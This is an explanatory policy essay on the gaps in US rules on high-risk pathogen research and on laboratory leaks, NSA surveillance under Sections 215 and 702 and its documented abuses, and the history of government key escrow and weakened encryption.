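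The ban relies on control of federal funding, so it leaves gaps. Institutions that take federal funds must report risky work that someone else pays for, but funding agencies may treat those reports as confidential business information. Companies that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. Purely computational design of new germs is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list. The ban also does not restrict what foreign governments fund.

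By late 2026 the new system wasn't yet working. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set deadlines of 18 October (90 days) for creating the review body and 17 November (120 days) for issuing guidance. On 24 November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still advised researchers to watch for guidance, and the research that NIH had flagged in 2025 was still paused. Another clause of the policy allows agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Work that may turn out to be allowed has been under interim suspension for about a year and a half.

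### What escapes from laboratories

Leaks are "not uncommon", according to a Homeland Security Newswire summary of a history by Chris Baraniuk in the medical journal BMJ. Sverdlovsk was a weapons plant, but ordinary laboratories and factories have had serious accidents too.

| Date | Place | Germ | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Birmingham, England | Smallpox | A medical photographer died, and her mother fell ill |
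| September 2003 | Singapore | SARS | One student fell ill |
| December 2003 | Taipei | SARS | One researcher fell ill |
| March–April 2004 | Beijing | SARS | Nine people fell ill, and one died |
| 2007 | Pirbright, England | Foot-and-mouth disease | Cattle on nearby farms fell ill |
| 2019 | Lanzhou, China | Brucella bacteria, from a vaccine factory | More than 10,000 people tested positive |

The three SARS episodes came after health workers had ended the original epidemic, which killed nearly 800 people. The Singapore student was working on a different virus, but his samples were contaminated with SARS. The Taipei researcher stayed home for several days after falling ill, reportedly because he feared disgracing his institute. In Beijing, at least two researchers at the national virology institute caught the virus separately. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected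 others. Officials identified the outbreak about four weeks after the first of these patients fell ill.

None of these accidents is known to have involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. SARS patients were also most infectious once they were very ill, which made the disease easier to contain. People with flu often spread it before they feel sick, so an escaped pandemic flu would be much harder to contain.

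In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the danger of this research. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. If an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic, each laboratory working on a transmissible new flu would have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting one each year. If that pandemic killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 to 10,000 deaths per laboratory per year.

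Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would start a pandemic far less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of several million, mostly because Fouchier assumed much more protection from his precautions, such as vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets. Multiplying the chances that each precaution fails is correct only if the failures are independent, and a badly run laboratory is likely to neglect several precautions at once. His figure is therefore hard to believe, though his laboratory may well be more careful than the average one behind the other estimate.

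The main argument for making accident records public is that better records would narrow this gap. People who live near a laboratory also have an interest in knowing what has escaped from it. The argument for confidentiality is that workers who fear shame or punishment will say nothing, as the Taipei researcher did for several days. Airlines let pilots report mistakes without publishing their names, and laboratories could do the same. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, took more than six weeks to tell its leaders that they had shipped a mild flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and the delay did not make anyone outside the agency safer.

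American rules already tend towards openness. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires laboratories to report immediately any spill or accident in high containment that may have exposed someone, and NIH may release the reports in full. But these rules apply to work with genetically altered material, so they don't cover an infection with natural SARS virus, like Beijing's, although a separate federal programme covers some listed germs. A draft described by NIH (2026) in August would extend reporting to natural pathogens and require institutions to list the members of their safety committees on their websites. Public comment closed in October.

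### The origin of COVID-19

The largest dispute about a possible laboratory escape is still unresolved, partly because governments and scientists kept much of the evidence private. COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. Many of the earliest known patients had links to a market that sold live wild animals, and the first SARS epidemic began in that kind of trade. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and Wuhan also has a leading bat coronavirus laboratory, which had made altered versions of some of these viruses.

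American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. In 2023 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin too. Nearly all of these judgements were made with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. It couldn't rule out a laboratory origin, because China hadn't supplied the early patients' virus sequences and the laboratory records that the group had requested.

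This refusal is weak evidence of guilt, though people who suspect a laboratory often cite it. Chinese officials also concealed the first SARS epidemic in early 2003, which had nothing to do with a laboratory. A government might be just as secretive because it was embarrassed about its wildlife trade.

American and British science officials withheld information too. In March 2020 a paper in *Nature Medicine*, known as "Proximal Origin", argued against a laboratory origin and strongly influenced public opinion. *Names Missing from the COVID “Proximal Origins” Paper*, a critical post on Lyons-Weiler's personal newsletter, describes emails in which Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, arranged the discussions that led to the paper and suggested a change of wording. The published acknowledgments didn't mention his part. Anthony Fauci, the senior US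 infectious disease official, and Collins saw an early draft, but both deny editing the paper, and the emails include no sentence that either of them wrote. One author wrote privately that, without signs of deliberate engineering, nobody could tell natural evolution from an escape.

On 18 November 2026 the current NIH director asked the journal to investigate who had contributed. In July Fauci had refused to answer dozens of senators' questions about the pandemic, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, as AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reported. This has made many Americans less willing to believe the officials and scientists who say the virus had a natural origin, though none of it shows where the virus came from.

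Some of the evidence may be permanently lost. In January 2020 Chinese health authorities ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy early samples of the virus. An official later said the order was for safety.

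## What did surveillance after 2001 achieve, and how was it abused?

American surveillance after 2001 is hard to judge because the agencies that gained the power also hold most of the evidence about how they used it. Investigators of COVID-19's origin face a similar problem, since they depend on records that the Chinese government controls.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collect phone records and some messages inside the United States without court approval. That order led to two long-running programmes. One gathered the phone records of most Americans, and the other collects the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans.

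### Phone records under section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the government's argument that this covered nearly all the call records of certain phone companies. The ruling allowed *bulk collection*, which means gathering a whole population's records, not only those of suspects. Congress had created the court in 1978, after the Church Committee exposed decades of spying on American activists. Its judges met in secret and normally heard only the government's lawyers.

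The fullest public account of the NSA's phone records program is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency whose five members can read classified files. Every day, phone companies sent the NSA the time and length of each call and the numbers at both ends, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with that one, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group.

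If each phone has 50 contacts and none of them overlap, one search reaches 50 phones at the first step, 2,500 at the second and 125,000 at the third. The NSA said it searched for fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. On these assumptions, 300 searches could still reach over 35 million phones, although real contacts overlap a great deal.

The court renewed its order about every ninety days, but it depended on the government to report violations. In early 2009 government lawyers told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of almost 18,000 numbers, only about 2,000 of which had met the required standard. PCLOB blamed the programme's violations on its size and complexity and found no evidence of bad faith.

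The public knew none of this. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that it did. In August 2013, seven years after the court first approved the programme, one of its judges wrote the first opinion explaining why the programme was lawful. PCLOB disagreed by three votes to two. The majority pointed out that the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, and that section 215 didn't authorise the NSA to collect anything.

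### How Section 702 works

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, requires the NSA to choose individual targets. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the court to approve the categories of information they want, which currently cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. They also submit rules for choosing targets and searching the results. The court approves the categories and the rules but not the individual targets.

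NSA analysts pick the targets themselves. A target must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have relevant information. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The government orders phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications. Grayer's *FISA*, a CNN guide to the law, also mentions a "highly sensitive technique" that the government has used only since 2022 and has not described in public.

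When an American emails a target, the government gets the email. Analysts at the NSA, the CIA, the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI can then search the stored messages for that American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Officials call this a "US person query" and critics call it a "backdoor search". The FBI can search only messages from targets relevant to its own national security investigations, who are about 3% of all targets but still number more than 10,000. Unlike the NSA, the FBI can arrest the Americans whose messages it finds.

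Congress tightened the rules in 2024. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now approve each search for an American in advance, and FBI and Justice Department auditors both check it afterwards. The court must also hear from an independent lawyer before it approves the annual rules.

### From 54 disrupted plots to one suspect

In June 2013 General Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, told Congress that the two programmes had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. Politicians soon cited 54 disrupted plots. When Senator Patrick Leahy pressed him in October, Alexander agreed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. He conceded that phone records had made the difference in one or perhaps two cases.

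Only 12 of the 54 cases involved section 215. PCLOB's members read the classified files on all 12 and sorted the cases by what the phone records had contributed, placing some in more than one category.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped the FBI to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
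| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Showed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

PCLOB concluded that the programme had "minimal value" in protecting the country. In nearly every case where the records added details, the FBI had already obtained the same information in another way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a similar, earlier finding by President Obama's review group, which wrote in December 2013 that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks".

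The unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a Somali immigrant in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin some years earlier and closed the case, but now reopened it. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of sending $10,900 to the group. Prosecutors did not accuse the men of planning any attack.

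In September 2020 a federal appeals court ruled in Moalin's case that the bulk programme had broken the surveillance law and might well have been unconstitutional. The court upheld the convictions anyway, because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges had also read the classified file, and they wrote that it didn't support any impression officials' public statements may have given that the phone records were important to the case.

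Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the 2001 attacks. In early 2000 one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. But it knew the number in Yemen, so the government could have asked American phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but didn't tell the FBI. PCLOB seems right that the agencies had enough information and failed to share it.

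### The successor programme

In 2015 Congress ended bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need the court's approval for each search, which could extend up to two steps from the suspect, down from three. The compromise was sensible in principle, and its results are unusually easy to assess because PCLOB published its findings in 2020.

The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, some of them duplicates, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, though it had only about 11 targets. The companies also sent records that the NSA had no right to receive. The NSA deleted three years' worth of records in 2018 and suspended the programme in early 2019, and the programme's legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

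The programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to a statement by PCLOB members, and the NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports from it. The FBI learned something new from only two of them. In response, it checked one person and took no further action, and it opened one foreign intelligence investigation (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*).

### The best cases for Section 702

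Section 702 has a much better record. In September 2009 the NSA was reading the emails of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States emailed the courier to ask for the right mixture of ingredients for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver and was planning to bomb the New York subway. Agents followed him to New York, and he gave up the plan when he discovered they were watching him. Officials had also cited the case as a success for phone records, but those records supplied only another phone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

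In a separate report in July 2014, PCLOB found Section 702 valuable and effective. Its members had seen about 30 cases in which the programme first led the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. In 2023 the members again agreed that it was valuable, although a three-member majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans, as Marquis (2023), in *PCLOB’s Split on FISA Section 702, Explained*, describes. PCLOB's staff gave newer examples in 2026:

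- Intelligence from the programme helped foreign police to arrest people planning an attack on a "high-profile concert in Europe", probably one of the Taylor Swift concerts that organisers cancelled in Vienna in August 2024.
- In 2023 the FBI stopped an American who had picked out critical infrastructure sites to attack, less than a month after first identifying him. It had searched the database for him several times.
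- The FBI warned a former senior official that Iranian hackers had been researching him.

According to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV, officials also say Section 702 contributed to the 2022 drone strike that killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahri.

Officials' statistics are less persuasive than these cases. NSA reporting from Section 702 appeared in 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, up from 59% the year before. A contributor to Reason (2026) presents a similar figure as part of a strong case for renewal. But such figures measure how often analysts use the source, and analysts would often use a convenient source even if others could replace it. The CIA's director told Congress that Section 702 was responsible for 70% of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons, but nobody outside the government can check that.

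The evidence for searching the database for Americans is also weaker than the evidence for collecting foreigners' messages. In 2023 the FBI "struggled" to give PCLOB examples of such searches that had unique value in criminal investigations, according to a passage quoted by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits. A government could keep collecting the messages but require a warrant for these searches. Officials reply that warrants would be too slow, and that many searches are for Americans who may be victims of foreign hackers, not suspects.

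### Why is the effect so hard to judge?

Prevented attacks are hard to count, and it's often unclear what would have happened without the surveillance. Zazi's emails were crucial, but the NSA was already watching the courier, so the government might have obtained them with an ordinary court order. Intelligence officers also combine many sources, and PCLOB accepted that a tool could be useful without ever supplying the decisive clue.

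Attacks are also rare, so a useful programme could go several years without stopping one. PCLOB looked at about seven years of the phone records programme and found no disrupted plots. If such a programme stopped one attack every two and a half years on average, the chance of seeing none in seven years would be about 6%. If it stopped one a decade, the chance would be about 50%. The record is therefore strong evidence that the programme did not stop attacks often, but only weak evidence that it would not stop one occasionally. Officials made a version of this argument when they compared the programme to fire insurance. PCLOB replied that the programme had given no warning of three serious attempts: the subway plot, the airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009 and the Times Square car bomb of 2010. The more important objection is that ordinary, targeted requests could have produced nearly everything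 the bulk records did.

Because of secrecy, the agencies can choose which successes to publish, and outsiders can't see the failures. In 2014, Peter Bergen and colleagues at the New America Foundation tried to get around this problem by using public records to study 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism or linked to al-Qaeda and similar groups. They concluded that bulk phone records had helped start at most 1.8% of the investigations, and Section 702 had helped start 4.4%. The true shares could be higher, because they couldn't tell how many investigations had begun with intelligence that prosecutors never mentioned.

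The claim that surveillance had helped stop 54 plots was scaled back because senators questioned Alexander in public and PCLOB's members could read the files. Secrecy can also hurt an agency with a good record, because proving a success may show future targets what to avoid.

### Searches for protesters, donors and girlfriends

The surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" FBI violations of the search rules, according to Roll Call's *Privacy board recommends changes to Section 702 surveillance authority* (2023). Court opinions that the government released in May 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches, mostly in 2020 and early 2021.

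FBI staff searched surveillance data for 133 people arrested during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, and for people they suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign activity to justify a search. In 2022 an employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

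Some of this was carelessness. Until the summer of 2021, FBI software included Section 702 messages in a search unless the user excluded them, so many employees searched them by accident. The large totals can also mislead. The ACLU (2023), a civil liberties group, complained of close to 5 million FBI searches for Americans between 2019 and 2022, but more than 3 million of them were made in the first half of 2021, nearly all by one user looking for potential victims of Russian hackers.

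But someone had to decide to look up protesters and donors. There is no public evidence that the searches led to prosecutions or harassment. PCLOB argued in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for political repression because it can't capture everything an American writes. That is a reasonable point about the programme as designed, but a dishonest official could still learn a lot from a politician's foreign correspondence.

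The NSA's best-documented deliberate abuses had personal motives. In September 2013 its inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had knowingly misused surveillance systems, mostly to spy on partners, former partners or people who interested them. On his first day with access, one man looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A woman looked up a foreign number she had found in her husband's phone because she suspected an affair.

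The count of twelve cases in a decade is probably incomplete, since several came to light only because the employee confessed. If it were complete, it would be tiny for an agency with tens of thousands of employees.

### Did people read less?

PCLOB argued that bulk collection would discourage people from lawful activities, such as talking to a journalist, but it didn't measure the effect. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tried to measure it in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had drawn up for monitoring social media. He compared their monthly views over 32 months, before and after Snowden's documents became public in June 2013.

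Views of the Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects that Penney studied had been rising before June 2013, but then fell by nearly 30% and tended to decline afterwards. Penney found no similar drop in comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects, so a general fall in Wikipedia reading is an unlikely explanation.

The study can't rule out the effect of some other event in the same month, such as a change in news coverage. It also counts readers everywhere, including people abroad whom the NSA was always free to watch. Still, the timing and the comparison groups make fear of surveillance the most plausible explanation. Someone who avoids an article on car bombs loses very little, but the same caution would matter much more in someone deciding whether to call a reporter or a lawyer, which the study doesn't measure.

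### Reforms and the people who check them

Defenders of Section 702 reply that the FBI has fixed the problem. The totals PCLOB's staff reported for FBI searches for Americans, shown below, largely support them.

| Year | Search terms |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The Justice Department found that 98.66% of the searches in the year after April 2024 followed the rules. At that rate, the 2025 total would include about 100 improper searches, compared with hundreds of thousands a few years earlier. The department's inspector general and the surveillance court also concluded that the FBI had improved. Officials told PCLOB's staff that some agents avoid justified searches because they dislike the paperwork and fear discipline for simple mistakes, so the number of searches may have fallen too far.

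But the auditors review only the searches that the FBI identifies as searches for Americans. In 2024, the Justice Department discovered that FBI staff had been using a filter in one system to pick out particular people's messages without recording this as a search. PCLOB's staff thought the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter mostly narrowed the results of searches that the FBI had already run.

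Searches connected with politicians, journalists and religious groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI said that "significant operational need" was a likely reason but that it hadn't formally studied the increase. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists. Congress barred political appointees from approving searches, and the deputy director had traditionally been a career agent. For most of 2025 the deputy director was Dan Bongino, a former Secret Service agent who had become a pro-Trump podcaster. There is no public evidence that he approved an improper search, but a safeguard that depends on one official's independence is weaker when a president can choose that official.

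Outside checks have also weakened. In January 2025 President Trump removed PCLOB's three Democratic members. In May a judge ruled that the two removals challenged in court were unlawful, but an appeals court kept those members out of office. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who in 2023 had opposed the majority's call for court approval. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) covers the result. PCLOB's staff published their favourable report in April 2026 without a vote, because one member isn't a quorum. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board (PIAB) also reviews surveillance, but it has acknowledged that its oversight arm has no power to enforce or punish.

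The staff report has some value, since the inspector general and the court reached similar conclusions about the FBI's searches. But its examples of disrupted attacks come from the intelligence agencies, and the board no longer had all its members to test them, as it had in 2014.

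## Can a government hold a key to encryption that nobody else can use?

Legal powers such as Section 702 let a government collect people's messages, but analysts can't read properly encrypted ones. Since the 1970s officials have looked for a kind of encryption that shuts out thieves and foreign spies but lets the police in. If they found one, citizens would give up fairly little, because only a government with a warrant could read their messages. But the people who hold such a key would have to keep everyone else from stealing, copying or misusing it.

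### Keys and escrow

To encrypt a message, a computer scrambles it with a secret number, called a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. An attacker without the key can try every possible one. Each extra bit in a key's length doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long one computer testing a billion keys a second would take to try them all.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Example |
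|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | American software for export in the early 1990s |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 2.3 years | The US government's standard from 1977 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years | The Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years | Ordinary web traffic today |

A rich attacker with a million such computers could break a 56-bit key in just over a minute, but would need 38 years to break an 80-bit one.

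With these keys, the sender and the recipient have to agree on the same number beforehand. Armies and embassies could do that, but a shop and a customer who have never met can't. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a related private key, which the owner keeps secret and uses to unlock it. In practice the sender's computer picks a fresh ordinary key, encrypts the message with it, locks that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both.

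*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) explains how a government could add itself to this arrangement. The sender's computer would lock a second copy of the message's key with a public key belonging to an official agent. Police who intercepted the message could then ask the agent to unlock that copy. This is *key escrow*, in which a government or its agent holds the means of decryption. *Exceptional access* is the broader term for any built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data that is otherwise closed to outsiders.

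### Encryption as a munition

The NSA tried to stop the new encryption methods from spreading almost as soon as they appeared. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the agency failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. The agency then warned a professional body of engineers that a planned conference would break arms export rules. After bad press and congressional hearings, it began talking in 1979 to universities, which agreed to let it review some research within limits. Vermeer thinks controls worked fairly well while that agreement lasted. It broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and officials made decisions without them.

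The US government classified encryption products as munitions and generally barred companies from exporting mass-market programs with keys longer than 40 bits. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare time on about 120 computers to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days.

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting e-mail. Copies soon turned up abroad, and in 1993 federal prosecutors began to investigate whether he had exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, which people could export legally. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version page by page and turned it back into working software.

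Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who probably worried the NSA most, could still get it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which NSA engineers had designed and manufacturers would build into telephones. The chip would give Americans much stronger encryption, but the government would keep the keys. Each chip's key would be split between the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that neither agency could listen to calls on its own (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*).

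Splitting a key between two agencies can be very secure. Suppose one digit of the key is 7. One agency stores a random digit, say 9, and the other stores 8, because 9 and 8 make 17, which ends in 7. Neither agency can learn anything about the key from its digit alone. During a call, the phone would send a short block of data. Police with a court order and both halves of the split key could use that data to recover the key for that call.

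The encryption itself was strong for its time. A panel of outside experts estimated that it would be 36 years before guessing a Clipper key became as cheap as guessing a 56-bit key was in 1993. Clipper's key was 24 bits longer, and if computing power doubles every 18 months, 24 doublings take 36 years.

Few people outside the government wanted the Clipper chip. When NIST invited comments, only two of 320 were favourable, and in a poll the next March 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Some critics didn't trust the government with the keys. Diffie objected that the chip would make users rely on a third party again, a weakness he had helped to remove. Companies disliked a secret design from a single supplier, and many people suspected that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held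 the keys to.

In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's strong encryption and defeat the escrow.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (1994) conceded that government researchers had known the feature could be defeated. NIST pointed out that Blaze's techniques were too slow for most phone calls and didn't help anyone eavesdrop, and that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap would more likely use a different device. That last point was true, but it was also Leahy's objection to Clipper, which would have given police reliable access mainly to people who weren't trying to hide from them.

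### How the export controls ended

Officials spent the next few years promoting software escrow, in which certified companies would hold the keys, and offered to let firms export stronger products if they agreed to adopt it. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. That year President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the ordinary trade rules.

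Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, also challenged the government in court. He had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it. He sued in 1995, arguing that computer code is speech, as people who publish files for making guns have since argued. A federal judge agreed with him, and in May 1999 so did an appeals panel, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. Abelson and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that appeals courts declared the controls unconstitutional.

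In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. The Internet boom probably influenced the decision more than the lawsuits did. American firms expected to lose billions of dollars in sales, foreign companies already sold strong encryption, and the European Union was loosening its own controls.

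### What police lose, and what they gain by other means

A judge can authorise police to search a house, open a safe or tap a phone, and no criminal has a right to a place that a search warrant can't reach. Strong encryption creates something like such a place. After the murders at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, Prime Minister David Cameron said Britain must not allow a means of communication that the state couldn't read even in an extreme case with a signed warrant. Like Cameron, James Comey, then director of the FBI, sought access with legal authorisation rather than the power to read everyone's messages. He said he wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear rules, and thought it safer for engineers to plan for access than to improvise it later.

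The best evidence that encryption has hampered investigators concerns child abuse. At the end of 2023 Meta began to apply *end-to-end encryption*, which keeps the keys only on users' devices, to all personal chats on its Messenger service. The American clearing house for reports of online child abuse counted about 29 million incidents in 2024, down from 36 million the year before, and attributed part of the fall to this change. The raw totals overstate what investigators lost, since Facebook had found in 2020 that more than 90% of its reports concerned copies of material already reported. But each copy can still lead police to the person who shared it.

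FBI leaders said repeatedly that agents had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year. In May 2018 the FBI admitted it had miscounted, and the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* describes the best-known dispute over a locked phone, in which the FBI tried in 2016 to force Apple to unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of two people who had murdered 14 others in San Bernardino, California. The FBI dropped the case when a private company opened the phone.

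Police have also broken into whole networks. EncroChat sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 people, many of them drug traffickers. In the spring of 2020 French and Dutch investigators put their own software on the phones and read the messages for weeks. By June 2023 police had arrested more than 6,500 people and seized or frozen nearly €900 million, according to Europol, the EU's police agency. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, Anom, which led to more than 800 arrests around the world in June 2021.

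Anom was in effect a key escrow scheme whose users didn't know about the escrow. It worked because few people outside criminal networks had much reason to buy the phone, so a stolen key would have endangered few innocent people. That makes hacking and infiltration a reasonable substitute for exceptional access against organised crime, but they are less useful against a lone abuser on an ordinary phone. They also carry a risk of overreach. Investigators copied the messages of tens of thousands of EncroChat users without first showing a court that each was a suspect, and the French government kept the method secret from defence lawyers.

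### Can access stay with the right people?

Abelson and colleagues, 15 specialists who include Diffie and Blaze, give three reasons to expect that it can't.

Government access to encrypted messages would undo recent improvements in security. Many services now create a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in for a week gets about a week of messages. If police need to read messages from the past year, somebody must keep a way to unlock them, and a thief who stole it could read the whole year's messages. Modern systems also often use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove who wrote it, so anyone with a copy of the key could forge messages as well as read them.

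Building in government access would also make software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. When the NSA examined telephone switches built to let police tap calls, it found security problems in every one that manufacturers submitted.

Finally, a store of keys would attract the world's best hackers. Engineers normally protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or dividing it among several people, as the Clipper designers did. But police want answers quickly, which makes those precautions impractical. The United States alone has about 18,000 police agencies, and the officials who hold the key would have to tell real requests from fake ones. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers posing as police officers. Access to a key that only a government holds can therefore spread widely, because so many people must be able to request its use.

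Defenders can answer that technology companies already guard keys of this kind. Apple uses a secret key to approve software updates, and although a thief could do enormous damage with it, nobody is known to have stolen it. But in 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the e-mails of senior American officials, including the secretary of commerce. Even one of the richest and most experienced companies can lose such a key, and a key for the police would be used much more often.

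The most defensible proposals cover only locked phones in police custody. A thief would then need the phone as well as the key, so stealing the key couldn't expose millions of people at once. Abelson and colleagues still see serious problems. A manufacturer would have to check requests from thousands of agencies around the world, and governments such as China's could demand the same service for phones they took from dissidents or foreign visitors.

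Three breaches show what can happen to access that a government or company builds for its own use.

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people listened to the mobile phones of about 100 senior Greeks, including the prime minister. They used the feature for lawful wiretaps in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, but no court has convicted anyone.

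Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. One standard for generating them contained a weakness that whoever chose one of its constants could exploit, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that this was the NSA. Juniper used the standard in equipment that protects corporate and government networks. In 2015 it discovered that intruders had altered its code about three years earlier and replaced the constant with their own, which let them read traffic. This case bears most directly on the idea of a key that only one government can use, because the intruders could substitute their own key without stealing the original.

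In late 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires those companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. The hackers copied some of the information the companies had collected for police under court orders, which could have revealed to China which of its agents the FBI was watching. They also took many customers' call records and listened in on some politicians and officials. The hackers mostly entered through old equipment and poor passwords, and would have got in without the wiretap systems, but the 1994 law helped create something especially valuable for them to find. The case is therefore weaker evidence than critics of exceptional access often suggest when they cite it as proof that access built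 for police also lets in spies. In December 2024 federal cybersecurity officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps, a technology the FBI had spent years trying to limit.

### Weak keys that stayed in use

The 1990s export rules kept causing harm long after they ended. To serve foreign customers legally, engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into the software that secures websites, and much of that software still included them in 2015. That year, researchers found two flaws, called FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker on the same network trick a browser and a website into using the weak option, which relied on 512-bit public keys. Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table because mathematicians know faster ways to attack them than guessing. The FREAK researchers broke a 512-bit key in under eight hours for about $100 of rented computing. Logjam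 affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

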